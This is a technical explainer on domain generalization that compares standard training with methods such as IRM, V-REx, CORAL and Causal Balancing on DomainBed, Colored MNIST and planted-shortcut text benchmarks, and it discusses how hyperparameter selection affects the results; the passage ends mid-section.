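# Where domain generalization methods beat standard training

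## Standard training, domain generalization and what counts as a win

Domain generalization is the branch of machine learning that tries to build models that work on data from sources they have never seen. A hospital group might train a program to read X-rays from four hospitals and then install it in a fifth, where the scanners, patients and staff habits differ. Researchers call each source a domain, or sometimes an environment. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) cites earlier reports of performance drops of up to about 40% when programs that recognize a person's activity from a phone's motion sensors are used on unseen users or datasets. The cause is often a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so, or reverses, elsewhere. For example, a classifier of animal photographs may learn the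 background instead of the animal, and then do poorly on photographs from a camera with a different background.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) reviewed a decade of research in the field, covering a hundred articles and more than thirty algorithms. When they compared the best-known algorithms with standard training under equal conditions, almost all of the reported progress disappeared.

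### The two problems in formulas

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization (ERM), takes no account of where an example came from. The developer pools all the training data and looks for the model with the lowest average error on the pool. Write $x$ for an input such as an image, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the model and $\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The developer would like to minimize the expected loss over the distribution $P$ that generates the data,

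$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

but has only a finite sample from it. Standard training therefore minimizes the average over that sample. With $D$ training domains, $n_d$ examples from domain $d$ and $n$ examples in all, this is

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\ell\big(f(x_i^d),y_i^d\big).$$

If future data come from the same distribution as the pool, a low $\hat{R}$ on enough examples is good evidence of a low $R$. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) notes that the theoretical guarantees for ERM rely on independent draws from one fixed distribution.

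Domain generalization drops that condition. Each training domain $d$ has its own distribution $P^d$, and the test domain has a different one, $P^{D+1}$. The developer has labelled data from domains $1$ to $D$ and wants a model with low expected loss on $P^{D+1}$, but has no data from the test domain, not even unlabelled inputs. (With unlabelled test inputs, the problem is called unsupervised domain adaptation and is easier.) The set of possible labels is the same in every domain.

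This set-up assumes no relation between $P^{D+1}$ and the training domains, so no method can guarantee anything about performance on the test domain. If a model for a two-label task gets 90% of one test domain right, it gets 10% right on a domain with the same inputs and every label switched. The training data are compatible with both domains, so the developer cannot tell from them which to expect. Napoli and Borin therefore hold that the problem is feasible only if training and test domains share some structure. According to *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, even a guarantee that tolerates error needs assumptions connecting the region a learner has observed to the region of the test.

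Every method therefore assumes that something stays the same across domains, and the methods differ mainly in what that is. Standard training assumes the whole distribution stays the same, while CORAL, which aligns a network's internal features across domains, assumes only that the mean and covariance of those features do. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) assumes that the best classifier on top of the features stays the same. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call all of these assumptions untestable, including standard training's, because the evidence against them arrives only with the test domain. So a specialized method can beat standard training where its own assumption holds and standard training's fails, but an average over many datasets is a poor guide to where that happens.

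### DomainBed

Before 2020, researchers usually compared a new method with figures copied from earlier papers, which had used different networks, image processing and tuning methods, the last sometimes undisclosed. DomainBed, the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released that year, tests every method under the same protocol. The first version covered nine algorithms. The 2021 version, which supersedes it, covers fourteen, including standard training. All seven datasets consist of images.

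| Dataset | What differs between domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | how strongly a digit's color goes with its label, and in which direction | 2 | 70,000 |
| Rotated MNIST | angle of the digit, from 0 to 75 degrees | 10 | 70,000 |
| PACS | art, cartoon, photo, sketch | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | four collections of photographs | 5 | 10,729 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product picture, real photo | 65 | 15,588 |
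| Terra Incognita | location of the wildlife camera | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | six styles, from quick drawings to photos | 345 | 586,575 |

Each method is tested on a domain left out of its training. On PACS, for example, a method trains on art, cartoons and photos and is tested on sketches. This repeats until each domain has been the test domain, and the score is the average. Outside the two digit datasets, every method starts from the same network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, and uses the same random crops, flips and color changes. Each method gets 20 random draws of its hyperparameters, which are settings such as learning rate or penalty strength fixed before training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the study three times with new draws, starting weights and data splits, so that their standard errors include chance variation from tuning. In total, they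 trained 58,000 models.

With hyperparameters chosen on the training domains, standard training averaged 66.6% across the seven datasets. Nine of the thirteen alternatives scored lower. The best alternative, CORAL, scored 0.9 points higher, and no improvement was significant in a t-test at the 5% level. Earlier published gains shrank under the same procedure. Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), which repeatedly suppresses the features a network relies on most, was originally reported to reach 87.8% on PACS, but in DomainBed it reached 85.2%, against 85.5% for standard training. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised standard training's score by about 3.7 points.

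Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state their result more strongly than their tables support. They write that no method gains more than one point on average under any way of choosing hyperparameters, yet CORAL leads by 1.8 points under one of their three rules. They acknowledge that the comparison also partly favors a tie, because many of the methods become standard training when their penalty is tuned to zero. The average also hides differences on single datasets. Inter-domain Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, beat standard training by 1.6 points on Office-Home and lost by 1.7 on DomainNet, while its average gain was 0.1. Their conclusion holds for this collection of image tasks, and they say that nobody can prove a broad negative claim outside a stated setting. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) notes that most families of methods do beat standard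 training on artificial problems such as Colored MNIST.

### Three ways to choose the settings

In ordinary machine learning, the developer tries several hyperparameter settings and keeps the one that does best on held-out data resembling the test data. In domain generalization, no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and they compare three rules. Suppose a benchmark has domains A, B, C and D, with D as the test domain, and each domain is split into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).

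Training-domain selection trains a model for each setting on the large parts of A, B and C and keeps the setting with the highest accuracy on their small parts. This makes sense if D resembles the training domains, since a classical bound says the error on a new domain is at most the error on the old ones plus terms that include a measure of how far apart they are. But a shortcut present in A, B and C also raises accuracy on their small parts, so the rule tends to pick a model that uses it.

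Leave-one-domain-out selection simulates the real task using only the training data. For each setting, the developer trains one model on A and B, another on A and C, and another on B and C, scores each on the domain it missed, and averages the scores. The developer then trains a final model on all three domains with the best setting. This assumes that A, B, C and D are all draws from one larger distribution of domains, so that failing on a held-out C predicts failing on D. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) bases its theory on the same assumption, and describes it as milder than requiring every test domain to be a mixture of a few known prototypes. With three training domains, though, the developer has only three draws from which to judge the larger distribution.

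Oracle selection chooses the model using the small part of D itself, and the reported accuracy comes from the large part. A real user could not do this, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to rank methods. They use it to estimate how much better tuning could do, and they check accuracy on the small part only once per hyperparameter setting, at the end of training.

The selection rule changes the scores by more than most methods do. Standard training averaged 66.6% with training-domain selection, 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out selection and 68.7% with the oracle. The rule can also produce a misleading win. On Terra Incognita, Mixup beat standard training by 7.3 points (48.7% against 41.4%) with leave-one-domain-out selection, but by only 1.8 points with training-domain selection and 1.4 with the oracle. Mixup scored about the same under the two rules a real user could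 apply, while standard training scored 4.7 points lower with leave-one-domain-out selection because that rule picked poor settings for it.

The accuracy lost to imperfect selection varies by problem. In Napoli and Borin's phone-sensor experiments with the fullest combinations of training techniques, selection on the training domains recovered 53% of the gain available to an oracle when the test was a new dataset, but only 26% when the test was a new position of the phone on the body.

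### The comparison in 2026

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, May 2026) extends the DomainBed approach from single images to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares standard training with eight specialized methods on six datasets. The tasks are recognizing actions, diagnosing faults in electric motors and judging the sentiment of speakers on video. The benchmark covers 95 pairings of training and test domains and 7,402 trained networks. All methods use the same encoders, data splits and optimizer, and each is run with its default settings and ten randomly drawn ones. Dong and colleagues choose among these settings by training-domain selection and average the results of the chosen one over three random seeds.

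| Task, with inputs | Standard training | Best specialized method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (HAC), video and audio | 68.93 | 70.95 (MOOSA) | 2.02 |
| Actions in three kitchens (EPIC-Kitchens), video and audio | 59.78 | 64.87 (MBCD) | 5.09 |
| Motor faults at four speeds (HUST Motor), vibration and sound | 69.90 | 78.23 (MOOSA) | 8.33 |
| Sentiment across datasets, video, audio and text | 65.63 | 66.60 (MOOSA) | 0.97 |
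| HAC with transformer encoders | 74.73 | 76.23 (JAT) | 1.50 |
| EPIC-Kitchens with transformer encoders | 56.01 | 56.70 (MBCD) | 0.69 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. That is right for sentiment and for HAC, where the standard deviation across seeds was 1.59 points for standard training and 1.26 for the leading method. But it understates the gains on the kitchen and motor data. Seven of the eight specialized methods beat standard training on both, and a lead of five or eight points is far larger than any in the DomainBed averages. Still, the kitchen gain nearly vanished when the researchers switched to transformer encoders, a newer type of network, and the motor results don't include a spread across seeds.

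The table also overstates the advantage of the specialized methods, because it shows the best of eight as judged by test scores, while a developer has to choose a method before seeing those scores. MBCD, which distills knowledge between the branches of a network while randomly dropping inputs, came first in the kitchens but last on the motors, 0.8 points below standard training. More varied data were a safer choice. On the motors, going from one training domain to three raised the score of standard training from 42.63% to 69.90%, more than three times the gain from the best method.

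Napoli and Borin reached a similar conclusion in September 2026 with more than 410,000 experiments on phone sensors. Across four network architectures, the twelve alternative training objectives rarely beat standard training consistently. Changes to the network itself gave the clearest gains of any single component. Some combinations of components did better than their parts, but which ones did so depended on the architecture and the kind of shift.

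### What a win requires

A specialized method has beaten standard training if both had the same architecture and tuning budget, the gain exceeds the run-to-run error, and the researchers state how they selected hyperparameters.

The architecture condition covers pretraining too. Dong and colleagues tested CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web. On HAC, the largest version they tried reached 91.08% without any training on the source domains, some twenty points above the best specialized method. A method that starts from such a model can beat a weaker baseline without contributing anything of its own. On the kitchens the same model reached only 32.95%, so broad pretraining doesn't work equally well everywhere. Equal treatment also means re-running the baseline instead of copying its score. DomainBed's figure for standard training on Terra Incognita is 46.1%. *Connecting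 Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists 47.8%, and *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 49.0% from a fresh run. The 2026 paper also reports a new run of IB-ERM, which adds to standard training a limit on the information its features carry. Its published score was 56.4%, ten points above DomainBed's baseline, but the new run gave 50.3%, which is 1.3 points above the new baseline.

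Whether one method's lead over another is meaningful depends on the run-to-run error of the difference between them. On Terra Incognita in DomainBed, SagNet, which trains a network to ignore image style, scored 48.6% with a standard error of 1.0, against 46.1% with a standard error of 1.8 for standard training. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.0^2+1.8^2}\approx 2.1$, so the lead of 2.5 points is little more than one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Even a clearer lead is weaker evidence when it is the best of many, because thirteen methods on seven datasets make 91 comparisons, and a few will look significant by chance.

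Papers need to state how they selected models because each selection rule assumes different knowledge of the test domain. A win under oracle selection shows that good settings exist, but not that a developer could find them. The comparison is fair only if the baseline was also selected with the oracle.

A method can meet all three conditions and still owe its lead to something standard training never received. The extra information takes four main forms:

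- Domain labels record which source each training example came from. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* notes that most methods use them, while RSC, SagNet and the weight-averaging method SWAD do not.
- Group labels record the combination of class and shortcut in each example, such as a cow photographed on a beach.
- Knowledge of the shortcut means that the developer can name the misleading feature and change the data or the loss to counter it.
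- Domain descriptions are facts about each source, such as a camera's location or an annotator's background, that are also available for the test domain.

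## Colored MNIST: penalizing features that change between domains

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) reported a far larger gain over standard training than any in the DomainBed averages. On Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset they designed to make standard training fail, their method reached 66.9% accuracy on the test domain. Standard training reached 17.1%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. The dataset is simple enough that a reader can work out by hand why standard training fails, how the invariance penalty helps, and how strong the penalty has to be.

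### How the dataset works

MNIST is a collection of small gray images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turn it into a two-label problem in three steps:

1. They give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. They flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. They color the image red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the color with a probability that depends on the domain. This probability is 20% and 10% in the two training domains and 90% in the test domain.

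| Domain | Color matches the label | Digit shape matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Training domain A | 80% | 75% |
| Training domain B | 90% | 75% |
| Test domain ("reversed") | 10% | 75% |

Here, "shape" means only whether the digit is low or high. Because of the label noise, no model that ignores color can exceed 75% accuracy in any domain.

Standard training pools the two training domains, where color matches the label 85% of the time on average and shape 75%. A model that follows color therefore has lower training error than one that follows shape, but in the reversed domain it is right only 10% of the time. Color and shape are independent given the label, so the best rule on the pooled data adds their contributions to the log-odds. Red adds $\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx 1.73$ to the log-odds of label 1, and a high digit adds $\ln(0.75/0.25)\approx 1.10$. When the two features disagree, the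 larger color term decides the prediction, so the rule makes the same predictions as one that uses color alone. More data from the same two domains would not change this.

The only sign that color is unreliable is the difference between 80% and 90%. The methods in this section try to use this difference, which pooling the data hides.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an image into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. With $R^e$ for the expected loss in domain $e$ and $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ for the set of training domains, the objective is

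$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

The constraint requires a single classifier to be the best possible one in every training domain. A representation that keeps only the color violates it, because the best classifier gives red a log-odds of $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ in domain A and $\ln 9\approx 2.20$ in domain B. A representation that keeps only the shape satisfies it, because the best log-odds for a high digit is $\ln 3$ in both domains.

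The idea comes from the study of causality. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which a quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1 no matter how noisy the domain is, but including $X_2$ makes the coefficients change with the noise. Under their definition of which changes to the system are allowed, a predictor is invariant across all possible domains exactly when it uses only the direct causes of $Y$.

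The constraint is hard to compute, because checking it means solving another optimization problem for every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. The gradient measures how the loss in one domain would change if every output were scaled slightly up or down, making the model more or less confident. If the gradient is zero in a domain, rescaling the outputs brings no first-order improvement there. The weight $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda=0$ gives standard training.

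V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), compares the losses directly:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}R^e(\Phi)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R^e(\Phi)\}_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}\big).$$

A model that does well in domain B and less well in domain A has high variance in its losses, so a large $\beta$ pushes training toward models with equal losses. "Extrapolation" refers to a related method in the same paper, MM-REx, which minimizes the worst loss over weighted combinations of the training domains and allows negative weights. On Colored MNIST, giving domain A a weight of 8 and domain B a weight of −7 produces a combination in which color matches the label $8\times 80\%-7\times 90\%=10\%$ of the time, as in the reversed domain. The two training domains therefore contain enough information to reconstruct the test domain, if weights this extreme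 are allowed.

### The penalty worked by hand

Take a rule that outputs a log-odds of $+a$ for red and $-a$ for green, with $a=\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx 1.73$, the best value on the pooled data. In a domain where color matches the label with frequency $q$, the usual logistic loss after multiplying the output by $w$ is

$$R(w)=q\ln(1+e^{-wa})+(1-q)\ln(1+e^{wa}),$$

and its slope at $w=1$ works out to $a(0.85-q)$. In domain A the slope is $1.73\times 0.05\approx +0.087$, so the rule is overconfident there. In domain B it is $-0.087$, so the rule is not confident enough. A shape-only rule with log-odds $\pm\ln 3$ has a slope of zero in both domains.

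| Rule | Mean training loss | Slope in A | Slope in B | Training accuracy | Accuracy on reversed domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color only | 0.423 | +0.087 | −0.087 | 85% | 10% |
| Color and shape | 0.354 | +0.058 | −0.058 | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Always undecided | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

IRMv1's objective is the sum of the two domains' losses plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the two squared slopes. The objective is $0.845+0.0150\lambda$ for the color rule and $1.125$ at any $\lambda$ for the shape rule. The shape rule has the lower objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 19. At $\lambda=10$, for example, the color rule still has the lower objective despite the penalty.

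That comparison covers only these two rules. The rule that combines color and shape has a lower loss than either and a smaller penalty than the color rule, and the shape rule beats it only when $\lambda$ is above about 62. A network can represent many other mixtures, so training may settle on shape at a different weight. The objective still needs the loss term because a model that always outputs zero also has no penalty (last row of the table).

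V-REx behaves much like IRMv1 here. The color rule has a loss of 0.509 in domain A and 0.336 in domain B, so the variance is 0.0075, the same as the squared slope in IRMv1. The shape rule has a loss of 0.562 in both domains, so its variance is zero. Since V-REx adds the variance once, while IRMv1 adds a squared slope for each domain, $\beta$ has to exceed about 37 for the shape rule to beat the color rule.

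### The original results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks ten times with each method.

| Model | Accuracy on training domains | Accuracy on reversed domain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| Standard training on gray images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

Standard training's 87.4% is above the 85% that any general rule can reach on the training domains, so the network had probably memorized some of the flipped labels. IRM came within about six points of the network trained without color, using domain labels but no indication that color was the shortcut. Its gain over standard training was about fifty points, too large to be chance given a run-to-run deviation of 2.5. On the training domains, IRM was 16.6 points less accurate than standard training.

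A perfect shape rule is right 75% of the time in every domain, while a color rule is right as often as color matches the label. Using IRM therefore makes sense only if the developer expects color to match the label less than 75% of the time in the new domain. If color matched the label 85% of the time there, standard training would be the better choice by ten points.

IRM's success also depends on how the shortcut varies between the training domains. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports tests of IRM, using the original code, on a different version of Colored MNIST with two colors for each label. One test used four training domains, each with a fixed color per label. Another used two domains in which each label's two colors appeared in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than standard training in either test, while a model trained on gray images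 did perfectly. The theory predicts this result if the two labels shared no colors, because each color would then indicate the same label in every training domain, and color would pass the invariance test as well as shape does.

### What DomainBed found

In the first version of DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained the following accuracies on Colored MNIST under the three selection rules, averaged over the three held-out domains.

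| Selection rule | Standard training | IRM | CORAL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 29.9 | 42.6 |
| Oracle | 58.5 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 63.4 |

Like CORAL, MMD aligns the distribution of a network's features across domains, but it uses a different measure of distance. Under training-domain selection, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%, and IRM's advantage disappeared. With oracle selection, IRM's advantage returned and was 11.7 points.

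Accuracy differs widely between held-out domains. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Saxon and colleagues, 2022) lists the results of the 2021 version separately for each one. With training-domain selection, standard training scored 71.7% when the 90% domain was held out, 72.9% when the 80% domain was, and 10.0% on the reversed domain. The first two scores are good because the training data then included the reversed domain. Pooling it with a domain where color matches 80% or 90% of the time lowers the overall match to 45% or 50%. Color is then nearly useless, so standard training learns to use shape without any penalty. On the reversed domain, IRM scored 10.2%, CORAL 9.9% and GroupDRO, which gives more weight to domains with larger errors, 10.0%. V-REx averaged 51.8% over the three domains in the same version, consistent with this pattern.

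Training-domain selection almost guarantees this result. The held-out images from the training domains are colored the same way as the training images, so a model that follows color scores about 85% on them and a model that follows shape scores at most 75%. Among the 20 random settings for IRM, those with a penalty strong enough to remove color score about ten points lower on these images than those with a penalty too weak to matter, so the selection rule discards the settings that work. In the original results, standard training also beats IRM on the training domains, by 87.4% to 70.8%.

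Leave-one-domain-out selection did worse than training-domain selection, probably because of how the dataset is built. When the 90% domain is the test domain, the 80% domain and the reversed domain are left for training. A model trained on the 80% domain alone learns to follow color and scores about 10% on the reversed domain. A model trained on the reversed domain alone learns the opposite color rule and scores about 20% on the 80% domain. Settings under which a network barely learns anything score about 50%, so the procedure selects them. Accuracy near 50% on two test domains and 10% on the reversed domain would average about 37%, close to the 34.2% for standard training and 36.3% for IRM.

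Oracle selection shows that good settings were among those tried. With oracle selection, IRM reached 58.5% on the reversed domain alone and standard training reached 28.7%, according to figures that Wang and colleagues list. The penalty works as intended, but a developer has to know something about the test domain to set its weight. Because color reverses completely between training and test here, even a rough idea of the test domain, such as "color may not be reliable", would be enough to choose a good weight.

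### Causal Balancing

Wang and colleagues exceeded 10% accuracy on the reversed domain with training-domain selection. Their method, Causal Balancing, changes which images go into each training batch but not the training loss.

Causal Balancing assumes that an image $X$ depends on its label $Y$ and a hidden variable $Z$, which covers everything else, such as color or drawing style. $Y$ and $Z$ produce the image in the same way in every domain, but the correlation between them differs. On Colored MNIST, $Z$ is mainly the color. If a researcher could sample images in which $Y$ and $Z$ are independent, standard training would ignore $Z$ because it would carry no information about the label. Causal Balancing approximates such a sample in two stages.

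In the first, the method learns $Z$ from the data with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The network also receives the label and the domain, so the numbers need to hold only what the label doesn't explain. When Wang and colleagues kept $Z$ fixed and generated an image with the other label, the digit changed but the color and some of the style stayed the same.

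In the second stage, the method computes for each image how likely each label is given its $Z$, using Bayes' rule:

$$p^e(Y=y\mid Z)=\frac{p^e(Z\mid Y=y)\,p^e(Y=y)}{\sum_{i}p^e(Z\mid Y=i)\,p^e(Y=i)}.$$

Medical statisticians use the same quantity, the propensity score, to compare treated and untreated patients who were equally likely to get the treatment. For each image, the method then adds to the batch one or more images from the same domain that have a different label and the closest available score. In domain B, for example, 100 red images include about 90 with label 1 and 10 with label 0. If each gets a red partner with the other label, there are 100 red images with each label. Red then no longer predicts the label, while shape still matches it 75% of the time.

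| Training method | Reversed domain, usual batches | Reversed domain, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 37.6 ± 2.9 |
| IRM | 10.2 ± 0.3 | 31.1 ± 8.6 |
| GroupDRO | 10.0 ± 0.2 | 17.0 ± 3.5 |
| CORAL | 9.9 ± 0.1 | 57.2 ± 3.4 |

The gains for standard training and CORAL are many times the run-to-run deviation, while those for IRM and GroupDRO are only about two deviations. But 37.6% is still worse than guessing, so the balancing weakened the color shortcut without removing it. Perfect balancing would bring standard training close to 75%. Only CORAL with balanced batches exceeded 50%.

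The method also passed training-domain selection, but this is little evidence about the selection rule. Wang and colleagues took the hyperparameters of the underlying methods from DomainBed's logs and used training-domain selection to tune only the number of partners for each image, which can only be one when there are two labels. Every candidate setting included balancing, so training-domain selection could not reject it. Had it compared balanced with unbalanced training, it would very likely have preferred the unbalanced version, for the same reason that it rejects a strong IRM penalty. The researcher made the important choice, to balance the data, before looking at any accuracy, by deciding not to trust the correlation between the label and everything else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no selection rule for the method. They considered balancing the held-out images too,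 but doubted that a validation set of the usual small size would give good matches.

The assumptions about $Z$ are fairly demanding. The label must help to produce the image, and an image must determine both its label and its $Z$. Wang and colleagues can guarantee that the network recovers $Z$ only if the number of labels times the number of training domains is greater than $nk$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions in $Z$ and $k$ is the number of statistics describing each dimension. On Colored MNIST that product is four, which allows at most three dimensions at $k=1$. On a version with ten digit classes and ten colors the product is twenty, and balanced batches raised accuracy from 14.25% with standard training to 69.8%, again with training-domain selection. There, the accuracy of standard training fell linearly as the test domain moved away from the training domains, while that of balanced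 training stayed almost level.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a classifier trained on perfectly balanced data has the lowest worst-case loss over all domains. The proof assumes that for any domain in which $Y$ and $Z$ are correlated, the best classifier for that domain does worse than guessing in some other domain. Colored MNIST fits this assumption exactly, but it is less plausible when a shortcut only gets somewhat weaker in new domains.

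On the full DomainBed suite, balanced batches raised CORAL's average over the seven datasets from 67.5% to 69.7%. Nearly all of that gain came from Colored MNIST, which improved by 15.1 points. On the other six datasets, CORAL's changes ranged from a loss of 2.4 points on VLCS to a gain of 2.4 on DomainNet.

### When invariance penalties fail

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, IRM's invariance across the training domains implies invariance everywhere if the domains are varied enough and number more than $d-r+d/r$, where $d$ is the number of input features and $r$ is the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. With ten features, a representation that keeps five directions needs more than seven domains, and one that keeps a single direction needs more than nineteen. Real datasets seldom have that many. They call the theorem pessimistic and note that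 two domains were enough in their Colored MNIST experiment.

Two training domains were enough because color was the only shortcut. Suppose each image also had a thick or thin border that matched the label 90% of the time in domain A and 80% in domain B, while color matched it 80% of the time in A and 90% in B. A representation could then count only how many of the two shortcuts point to label 1. In both domains, color and border are both right in 72% of images, both wrong in 2% and split in 26%. The best classifier using this count is therefore the same in both domains, so the representation satisfies the original IRM constraint, not just the penalty in IRMv1. Its loss is 0.272, less than half that of the shape rule, so it does better on IRM's objective at any penalty weight. If both shortcuts reverse at test, it scores 10%. Adding a third training domain in which both shortcuts matched 80%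 of the time would rule it out, because the best classifier would be different there. Wang and colleagues cite *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a 2020 theoretical paper by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, among the studies arguing that such methods often don't achieve the invariance they aim for.

IRMv1 also requires less than IRM. IRM requires that, for each value of the model's output, the label be equally likely in every domain. IRMv1 requires only that one average per domain, the slope, be zero. A model that sees only color and shape has four outputs, one for each combination, and the two training domains impose two equations on them. Near the shape rule, this leaves a two-parameter family of models with a penalty of exactly zero. Nearly all of them use color to some extent, and the penalty can't distinguish between them. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether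 the two terms of the objective together rule out every non-invariant predictor.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports experiments on this gap, including some in which color had the stable relation to the label and digit shape had the changing one, the reverse of the usual setup. IRMv1's failures were more evident in the reversed version. Part of its original success may therefore depend on which feature was stable.

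Large networks can also bring both penalties close to zero by memorizing the training labels. A network that fits every label with near certainty, including the flipped ones, has almost zero loss in every domain. The slopes are then almost zero too, since rescaling the outputs can hardly reduce the loss, and so is the variance in V-REx, because the losses are nearly equal. This is true no matter which features the network uses on new images. Memorization like this can happen on Colored MNIST with a big enough network and long enough training, so a small penalty at the end of training may not mean that the model is invariant.

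*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* splits a trained network's error on the test domain into four parts: failure to fit the training data, features that don't separate the classes in the test domain, features that separate them but in a different way than in training, and a classifier that doesn't use a solution the features would allow. To measure invariance, the researchers trained a second classifier to tell from the features which domain an image came from. On Colored MNIST, most methods made the training domains hard to tell apart from each other, but did not make the unseen domain hard to tell apart from them. This is plausible because color and shape agree in 65% of the images in domain A and 70% in domain B, but in only 30% in the reversed domain. A network that uses both color and shape therefore needs to adjust very little to make A and B look alike.

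Most proposed repairs address the theory or the penalty but leave researchers to choose the penalty's weight. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) are a partial exception. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, they argue that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification, change its variance term slightly, and derive a scheme for tuning the penalty's weight. They claim the new penalty finds an invariant predictor only under certain conditions. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) gives V-REx a more general form, in which its ability to extrapolate depends on how diverse the training domains are and how they are weighted. Both approaches still need domains that differ in the right way.

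Arjovsky and colleagues did not expect invariance to help everywhere. In the dialogue that closes their paper, they suggest that when people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label tends to be the same in every domain, so standard training has a good chance of succeeding. That description fits most of the DomainBed datasets. Arjovsky and colleagues expected invariance to help more when the label doesn't come from the input, such as when predicting the result of a tumor biopsy from an X-ray of the same patient.

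## Planted shortcuts in hospital records, text and synthetic photographs

Colored MNIST combines a very simple shortcut with very simple images, so IRM's gain on it may not carry over to richer data. Researchers can check this by applying the same design to other data. They plant a shortcut whose strength differs between the training domains, reverse it in the test domain, and compare specialized methods with standard training. In such experiments, IRM beat standard training by wide margins on text, no method gained much on intensive-care records, and CORAL gained clearly on computer-generated photographs while IRM did not.

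### Text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, used 100,000 Amazon book reviews (helpful or unhelpful), 127,600 news articles from the AG News collection (four topics) and 87,533 film descriptions from IMDB (thriller or romance). DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, turns each text into 768 numbers. The researchers froze DistilBERT and trained only a linear layer on top of it. Standard training and IRM therefore adjust the same few weights and differ only in the training objective. For each dataset, the researchers produced a shortcut in three ways:

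- For a label-generated shortcut, they flip 20% of the training labels and then insert a code word before every common function word, such as "the" or "of". On the book reviews, the code words are "moon" and "sun". The code word matches the label in 70% of texts in one training domain, in 90% in the other and never in the test domain.
- For confounding, a hidden variable influences the label, and the code word is a noisy copy of the hidden variable. The copy is wrong 1% of the time in one training domain, 10% in the other and always in the test domain.
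- For selection bias, they leave the texts alone and choose which ones to keep, so that an existing feature fits the label in 70% and 90% of the texts. The feature is the star rating for book reviews and the length for the other two datasets. The test domain contains only texts in which the feature misleads.

The table gives test-domain accuracy in percent, first for standard training and then for IRM, averaged over three runs.

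| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

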